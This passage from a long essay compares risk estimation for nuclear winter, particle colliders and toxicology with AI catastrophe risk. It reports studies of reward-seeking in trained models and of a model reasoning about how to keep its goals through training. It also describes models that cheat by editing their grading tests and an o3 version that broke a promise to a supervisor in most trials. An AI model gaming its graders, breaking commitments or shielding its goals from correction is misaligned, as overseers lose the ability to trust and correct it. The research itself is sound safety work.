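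This is good evidence that smoke keeps rising once it is high, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city would make or how much of it would get that high. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would produce an estimated 150 million tons of smoke, 25,000 times as much as the Canadian fires, so the model has to be right far outside the range of the test.

Researchers still disagree most about how much fuel would burn and how high the soot would rise. Since 2007 several groups have simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and most found worldwide effects. Scouras and his co-authors report that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found almost none. Robock and his colleagues had assumed that a certain amount of soot was already high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated a fire in a city modeled on a suburb of Atlanta, and most of the soot stayed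 low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that a suburb contains too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. The two sides disagree about the inputs to the climate models, so better models cannot settle the dispute.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no simulations of its own and gave no figure for the cooling. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but understand the fires and their emissions much less well. Major unknowns include how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and how much soot would wash out in rain.

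Climate models are credible partly because they have been tested against volcanic eruptions. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues predicted that its particles would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, which is close to what happened. Urban fires have no equivalent test. The National Academies recommend comparing models one step at a time. Several teams would simulate the same step from identical inputs, and their lowest and highest results would become the inputs for the next step. This would show which step causes a disagreement, but it would not reveal a process that every team had left out.

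In all these cases, scientists understood the main mechanism well before they could say how large the effect would be. Omissions made the predicted harm too small for Castle Bravo and the Antarctic, and too large for Kuwait. An analyst who suspects an omission can sometimes work out which way it skews the prediction. Leaving out an energy source makes a bomb look too weak, and leaving out rain makes smoke seem to last too long. If nobody has thought of the missing process, nobody can work this out, so it is a mistake to assume that a simplified model overstates the harm.

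### Do most goals give reasons to seek power?

The best-known theoretical argument about advanced AI is that a system with almost any goal has reasons to seek power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Whether a system's goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess, it will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. These reasons apply even if nobody gave the system a desire for power.

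*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open. In a simple case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among 99 others. If a goal picked at random is equally likely to rank any of the 100 outcomes highest, staying on is the best choice for 99% of goals.

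The proof is correct, but critics doubt that it is informative about real systems. It concerns goals picked at random, whereas developers choose what to reward. The percentages also depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the 99 outcomes are variations on three, the share of goals that favour staying on drops to 75%. The theorem also assumes machines that find the best possible plan, which trained systems generally don't. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many decision-making methods that don't find the best plan, but they still had to assume that small changes to the system would redirect it towards other outcomes.

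The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument, granting that an AI system's desires might be random. He found biases towards keeping options open and towards preserving present desires, but no general bias towards gathering resources. Gallow concluded that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. Keeping options open, as a chess program does in nearly every game, is also much milder than taking options away from people.

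Most critics accept that some goals give a system reasons to resist being switched off. The theorems do not establish how strong these reasons would be in a system trained to accept correction, because they start from a goal and do not describe how training produces one.

### Which behaviour training selects for

Some researchers are trying to build a theory of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A behaviour that tends to come with high scores therefore spreads, much as a useful gene spreads through a population.

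The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation from population genetics to this process. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, its log-odds, which are the logarithm of π/(1 − π), change with each batch of training by about

2kgπ(1 − π)

Here g is how much better attempts with the behaviour score than attempts without it, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. The rarer a behaviour is, the more slowly it grows. If k and g stay the same, going from 1 attempt in 1,000 to 1 in 100 takes roughly ten times as long as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. So a behaviour that training favours could be too rare to notice for most of a run and then quickly become common.

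Beam's developers measured how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much the scoring favoured it. They set k using one training run, predicted how far different parts of the reward would rise in other runs, and compared the predictions with results from 318 runs. They found that the two measurements together predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than the first alone. This tested the theory against outcomes, but the developers were raising these scores on purpose, and k may change with the training method, unlike the strength of gravity.

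A separate line of work asks when training produces reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on that. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. If p is the chance of reward-seeking, then

average score = p × (score with reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (score without it)

When a model trains in a single environment, such as one game, reward-seeking may lose out to skills specific to that game. But if the model trains in a hundred environments, a trick learned in one may be useless in the other 99, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. In simulations where reward-seeking has an advantage at the start and carries over between environments, it takes over once the training is varied enough. The less common it is at first, the more varied the training must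 be.

The post acknowledges unrealistic assumptions, including that all attempts fall into two kinds, and suggests testing the idea on small models where researchers can measure or set each quantity. It adds that the same reasoning could apply to power-seeking if power-seeking helps in enough training tasks.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test claims that they have mostly argued about in words. The team verified the framework across several training set-ups and models. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

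Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In December, vigji tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

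These results don't necessarily conflict, since the two models' training may have differed in length or variety, and the theory allows for that. But a theory that can explain either result after the fact gains little support. A better test would be to measure the variety of a planned training run, predict how much reward-seeking it will produce, and then check. The o3 experiment could not test the prediction about variety because all the versions came from the same run.

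### The missing steps to catastrophe

Even a reliable prediction of reward-seeking would not be enough to predict harm, because a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as its developers intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Whether such a model would cheat when nobody is grading depends on the goals it learned, which its training scores may not show.

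More worryingly, a model with goals its developers did not intend might behave well in training so that training does not change those goals. To do this, it would have to reason about how its actions affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found examples of such reasoning in a current model without trying to elicit it. In those examples, the model appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. This shows that a current model can reason this way, but it is not evidence that the model has harmful goals.

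The *Apollo Update May 2026* says that whether future models will have such goals by default is still a central open question. Apollo has shifted its research from testing current models to studying how behaviour changes with training, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

The last physical step in predictions of nuclear winter, from soot in the stratosphere to a colder climate, is among the best tested. Researchers studying loss of control over AI have begun to test the first steps, in which training makes some behaviours more common than others. They have little evidence on whether a tendency to seek reward would turn into a tendency to seek power once a system is released, and no tested theory of what would happen if a system more capable than its overseers tried to keep that power while people worked to take it away.

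## When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a group of scientists reports that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. They calculated that figure assuming that their argument is sound. The chance that they have made a serious mistake is probably much greater than one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

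P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given". The scientists have estimated only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would barely change the total.

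The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. An error in the argument removes a reason for thinking the experiment safe, but it doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If this probability were only one in a million, the total probability of catastrophe would be two in a billion, close to what the scientists reported.

The correction usually raises very low estimates, which have almost no room to fall, and lowers very high ones, which have almost no room to rise. If the scientists were 99.9999% sure of a catastrophe, the chance of escape would be one in a million. A one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, with even odds of catastrophe if it is, would raise the chance of escape to about one in 2,000. Estimates in the middle hardly change. With the numbers in the first example, a reported 10% becomes 9.99%.

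Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take reported probabilities at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion still becomes about one in ten million.

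### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by asking whether its theory and model are adequate and whether its calculation is correct. If each of the three has a 99% chance of being right, given that the others are, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one program supplied numbers in imperial units to another that expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory but an inadequate model. For an inadequate theory, Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, and Kelvin did not know that radioactive decay heats it. (Kelvin's larger mistake was to treat the interior as a rigid solid, which the engineer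 John Perry criticised in 1895, so this was at least partly an error in the model.)

Nobody has good statistics on how often risk assessments contain serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The share of flawed papers may be higher, since many are never retracted, but physics may be less prone to error than medicine. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessment, and a long argument is more likely to contain an error because it involves many calculations.

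A second argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments, like backup pumps, can fail from a shared cause, and then the second one helps much less.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek, in *Scientific American*, compared a hypothetical product of such collisions to ice-nine, a fictional substance that would freeze an ocean on contact. After public concern surged, the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on possible disasters, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment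 Risk* (2016).

Wilczek's comparison was about strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while a strangelet would also contain strange quarks. Some theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than the ordinary kind. If so, a strangelet with a negative charge could attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes a worst case in which this process would continue until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius. People also worried that a collider might create a black hole or, if empty space is unstable, start a bubble of a different vacuum that would spread at the speed of light.

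Collisions similar to those at RHIC have occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei moving at nearly the speed of light, and they constantly hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, estimates that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, without turning the Moon into strange matter. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its first ten years.

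However, RHIC's beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving fast, and a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the strangelets from these collisions would be slow enough to drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy per thousand years, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

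Several bounds came out of this work. The last column multiplies each by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Collisions assumed to resemble RHIC's | Bound over ten years | Limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, including at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon | Gold-like nuclei on iron, including at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
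| Survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy only | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Rate of exploding stars | Heavy cosmic rays colliding in space | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei count, the Moon's survival gives no useful bound at all.

### What the bounds did and did not establish

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that this does not follow. If the risk equalled their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth during those 500 million years would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The true risk could lie anywhere below the bound, and if current theory is right, it is zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound.

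A bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of killing everyone allows 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people.

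In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. Kent later guessed how the mistake arose. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would survive with a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The Moon bounds in the table all use this 37% standard. By the rule of three, bounds with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

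Kent also asked how small a risk would be acceptable. Under British guidelines on nuclear waste, operators were supposed to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with the risk of extinction by asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objected that nobody would let an industry kill 10,000 people a year on the grounds that everyone dies anyway.

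Kent's standards may be impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, it can establish a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in a trillion. Kent accepts that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit, but then its supporters should say that the risk is worth taking rather than that it is negligible.

The Brookhaven panel (Jaffe and colleagues) mainly replied that they had never needed the bounds. A disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small strangelets last long enough to do harm, that they be negatively charged, and that a collision be able to make them. The panel gave theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions, and knew of no plausible suggestion for why a collision could make strangelets. They added that one can escape any empirical bound by making odd enough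 assumptions about physics, but that these assumptions do not make a disaster more likely.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists several ways the supernova bound could fail. For example, strangelets that decay after a second would never reach a star, but could still do damage on Earth. This doesn't show that such strangelets exist. Physicists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true, but here even a one-in-a-million chance would matter. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the yearly risk it was meant to rule out.

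Together, the theoretical case and the bounds are stronger than either alone, but Kent notes that they are not independent, because the bounds also rely on theory.

### The review for the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute was about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened near Geneva in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN argued in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. In 2004, a respected physicist questioned that theory, and CERN commissioned more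 work.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) also argues that the collisions are safe even if black holes do not evaporate. It estimates that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. Without evaporation, most black holes made by cosmic rays would be electrically charged, so the Earth or the Sun would stop them, and both have survived. A stable, neutral black hole might pass straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, but stay if a collider did. For that case, the review draws on calculations by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. According to these, such a black hole would either take billions of years to harm the Earth or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even those made by cosmic rays.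 Astronomers can see that old stars of both kinds have survived.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. By then, RHIC data had also shown that collisions between copper nuclei resembled those between gold nuclei, which supported the assumption that iron striking the Moon was a fair substitute. This evidence was useful for the LHC but came too late for the decision to start RHIC.

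Johnson suggests that the changing arguments may be a sign that the research began with its conclusion. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, and in 2010 Ellis called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis's reason was that the same cosmic-ray argument applies to each new worry. The later arguments are better than the earlier ones, but hardly anyone outside the field could check them. Opponents also went to court, but *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) explains that jurisdictional problems had kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits.

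Ord and colleagues did not think the review should settle the matter. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low. The possible reply that most surprises in physics have been harmless does not provide a number either.

### When only survivors can look at the record

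No disaster followed at either collider, but the Earth's survival is biased evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to report its destruction. The same bias applies to natural catastrophes that could have wiped out life in the past. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that even if such events typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, all observers would still find themselves on planets that had escaped them.

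The survival of other objects is better evidence than our own, because people could have observed their destruction. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than twice that age. The exception is vacuum decay, because its bubble would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them. The 2008 LHC review nevertheless cited the continued existence of the universe as evidence against vacuum decay, without correcting for the fact that nobody would have survived to observe the alternative.

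Tegmark and Bostrom's solution uses the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ is short, nearly all the regions that last long enough for observers to appear contain planets that formed early. Given estimates of when habitable planets formed, the Earth's late date implies with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years. They argue that natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least a thousand times as frequent as those in colliders, so the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² per year.

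In a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent calls this a "fundamental error". An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting until observers appear, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate of such disasters. Kent is right about asteroids and strangelets, but vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained a planet, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that under conservative assumptions the natural rate of dangerous events may be only ten times the rate in colliders, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

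By then, RHIC had been running for five years, and the argument for its safety had not accounted for this bias. The case illustrates the formula well because experts had missed a real flaw, but correcting it did not reveal a danger.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends the point to disasters that humanity might survive. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption that kills everyone 90% of the time. 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 9% of the 550 planets that still have people have had an eruption. Survivors who estimated the probability from their own history would, on average, think eruptions were 5.5 times rarer than they are.

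The more lethal a type of event is, the more the historical record understates its frequency, and the record contains no cases of events that nobody could survive. Ćirković and colleagues think this bias affects risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars when those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. The best remedy is evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly instead of counting the craters they left here.

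Some critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that there is a bias to correct. A history with no eruption is about twice as likely if the chance of an eruption is 1% as it is if the chance is 50%. People who take their own survival for granted should consider only planets with survivors. Of these, 91% have no eruption in their past if the chance is 50%, and 99.9% if it is 1%, so a quiet history is hardly evidence of safety. But survival is also more likely at the lower risk, 99% compared with 55%. Counting survival as evidence too restores the factor of two and removes the bias. Philosophers disagree about whether to count it.

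Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, accept that the bias is possible but find it probably small. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. They treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper bound on the yearly chance and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one.

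They then asked how much these bounds would change if people needed time to become capable of studying their own past. If gaining this ability took one chance event, the 1 in 87,000 bound would weaken by less than a factor of two, however rare the event was. When extinction is frequent, the few species that gain this ability must do so quickly, so their histories should be short. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

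The bias becomes severe only if becoming an observer always takes nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because some groups in Africa showed modern behaviour over 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe. Extinction rates of other mammals, which are less subject to the bias, also fit the bounds.

All of this concerns risks that our ancestors also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee covers newer dangers, and they name artificial general intelligence as a possible one.

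### Strong claims about AI

Physicists can point to cosmic rays as 10³¹ natural versions of the LHC, but advanced AI systems working in a human economy have never occurred in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of dangers includes hostile robots from space, but they explicitly exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. An argument that an AI system is safe therefore has to rest on tests, theory and safeguards, without billions of years of natural trials that could expose errors in the argument.

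Suppose a developer argues that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a catastrophe would then have a 1% chance, the total is

(0.9 × 0.000001) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks that a flaw would leave only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe gets about 2 in a million. The two would disagree by a factor of 500 even if they accepted every step of the developer's calculation, because they disagree about how dangerous the model would be without it.

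The developer could add a second argument, for instance that the model could not escape its containment even if it tried. If that argument also has a 10% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the 1 in 1,000 risk falls to about 1 in 10,000. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in both safety tests and containment tests, and then both arguments would fail together.

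The formula applies equally to confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose an argument puts the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at 99%. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability falls to 80%. With a 50% chance of a flaw, it falls to 52%. Even if a sound argument made catastrophe certain, the total could stay at 99% only if the chance of a flaw were about 1% or less. So small a chance of error is hard to defend for an argument about how future systems will acquire goals, because researchers have only begun to test theories of how current systems do.

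But 52% is still an enormous risk. Doubts about an argument for doom justify a low estimate of the risk only if there are also separate reasons to think the risk would be low if the argument failed.

Moderate estimates change less when the argument behind them may be wrong. Carlsmith's chain of premises gave a risk of 5%. If there is an even chance that the chain is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 20%, the overall risk is between 3% and 12.5%.

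## Carrying results over from substitutes and weaker systems

Researchers who study dangerous AI often have to test a substitute, such as an earlier model, a model they have deliberately given a fault, or a current model in a made-up situation. Toxicologists have relied on substitutes for far longer, and their successes and failures are a useful guide to what such evidence needs.

### From high doses to low doses

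In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated how many mice would be needed to test the effect of a very low dose of radiation directly. Experiments at high doses had shown that a dose of about 30 rem of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 0.15 rem, roughly the yearly dose that official bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase with 95% confidence would take 8 billion mice.

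Regulators instead use experiments at high doses, where the effect is large enough to measure, and extend a curve down to the doses people receive. They have to choose the curve. Each of the following doubles the mutation rate at 30 rem, as in Weinberg's example:

| Curve | Increase at 60 rem | At 30 rem | At 15 rem | At 0.15 rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 200% | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |
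| Straight line above a threshold of 2 rem | 207% | 100% | 46% | 0 |
| Slightly concave (dose to the power 0.9) | 187% | 100% | 54% | 0.85% |
| Quadratic (dose squared) | 400% | 100% | 25% | 0.0025% |

Measurements at 15 and 60 rem could rule out the quadratic curve, at least for those doses. The other three curves differ from one another there by less than a fifth, which an experiment could easily miss. But at 0.15 rem, one of them predicts no effect and another predicts an effect 70% larger than the straight line does.

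A dose-response curve can also change shape below the tested range. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays is quadratic at low doses. If the quadratic estimate in the table is right, the increase at 0.15 rem is 200 times smaller than the straight line implies. The number of mice needed for a direct test grows with the square of that factor, to about 300 trillion.

Mossman writes in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* that American regulators kept the straight line for estimating cancer risk because no rival theory seemed more plausible. Mossman adds that the line is easy to explain and gives a cautious estimate. But the estimate is cautious only if the true curve lies below the line, and the concave curve in the table lies above it at low doses. The dispute was still unresolved in 2001, when Shrader-Frechette, in *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological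 Controversy*, tried to advance it with mathematics instead of more animal experiments.

### The extrapolator's circle

Animal studies also require researchers to extrapolate from one species to another. To know that a mouse is a good substitute for a person, they have to know that a chemical acts in much the same way in both. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need the mouse. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*.

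Steel's answer is that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Researchers work out the whole chain of events in the animal, then compare it with people only at the stages where an important difference is likely. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses Steel's main example, aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes liver cancer in rats, but studies in mice found no such effect. People exposed to it get more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Feeding aflatoxin to volunteers to find out whether it causes cancer in people would be unethical.

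Researchers compared how mice, rats and people break down aflatoxin. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not. Human cells in a dish also formed the same damaging complexes between aflatoxin and DNA that researchers had found in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better substitute without following the whole process from food to tumour in a person.

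Comparing a substitute with humans supports extrapolation only if researchers compare the right stage of the process that causes harm. In 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered multiple organ failure within a day but survived. The developers had checked that the molecule the antibody binds to was the same in both species. In 2010, David Eastwood and colleagues traced the reaction to a type of immune cell that carries this molecule in people but not in those monkeys.

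In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and fallen ill, and the question was what had caused the illness. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that it is harder to predict the effect of something the target population has never encountered. Suppose a trial shows that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region. In a second region, where nobody owns a net, no survey data can show whether people would sleep under the nets or fish with them. Researchers could still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and they could ask people what they would do, though their answers might be unreliable.

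Predicting what a future AI system will do is a problem of the second kind. Researchers can study parts of the process in present systems, as with the mosquitoes. They can also ask the model what it would do, but evidence described below suggests that models do not always act as they say they would.

### Models with a planted fault

AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model that someone has deliberately given a fault, their closest equivalent to a laboratory mouse. One use is to check whether a detection method finds the known fault before trusting the method on models whose faults are unknown.

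Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this before their experiment on OpenAI's o3, which found growing reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model can behave just like one that shares its developers' aims, so the team distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about its grader.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. No document described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The team then counted how often each copy used a style *f*:

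gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users want it and the grader doesn't)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows its grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. An earlier version of the method, in which the documents described only one party's preference, didn't work because the models tended to infer that everyone else shared that preference.

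To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader, although the result had shifted towards users compared with the original model. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had learned its role less well than the other two. They may be right, but they could say so only because they knew the correct answer, which nobody will know for a new model.

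They also concede that training on a small set of examples may create a superficial habit, unlike a fault that develops on its own. A second check partly addresses this concern. The research group Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. Højmark's team did not help create these models, and none of the team's documents mentioned the trick. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the first cheating model, compared with 33 in the original. The gap in the second was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. This is better evidence than the first check because these faults came from the same kind of training that researchers suspect causes reward-seeking in commercial models.

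In one test of honesty, o3 has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. A late version from the training run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before the late version saw any documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the main change was that it became more honest after learning that honesty would score well.

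These results cover one training run and mostly short tasks. A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, since the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, so it is unclear what the failure to find the effect in Olmo 3 means. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might recognise that the belief was planted.

### Do chatbots help novices in the laboratory?

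In uplift trials, volunteers stand in for attackers, and harmless tasks for dangerous ones. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do.

The first trials used written answers. OpenAI published one in January 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. By May 2025, a small trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had shown a larger effect. Participants with the model scored 63% on a written plan, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

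Two trials published in 2026 support different conclusions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

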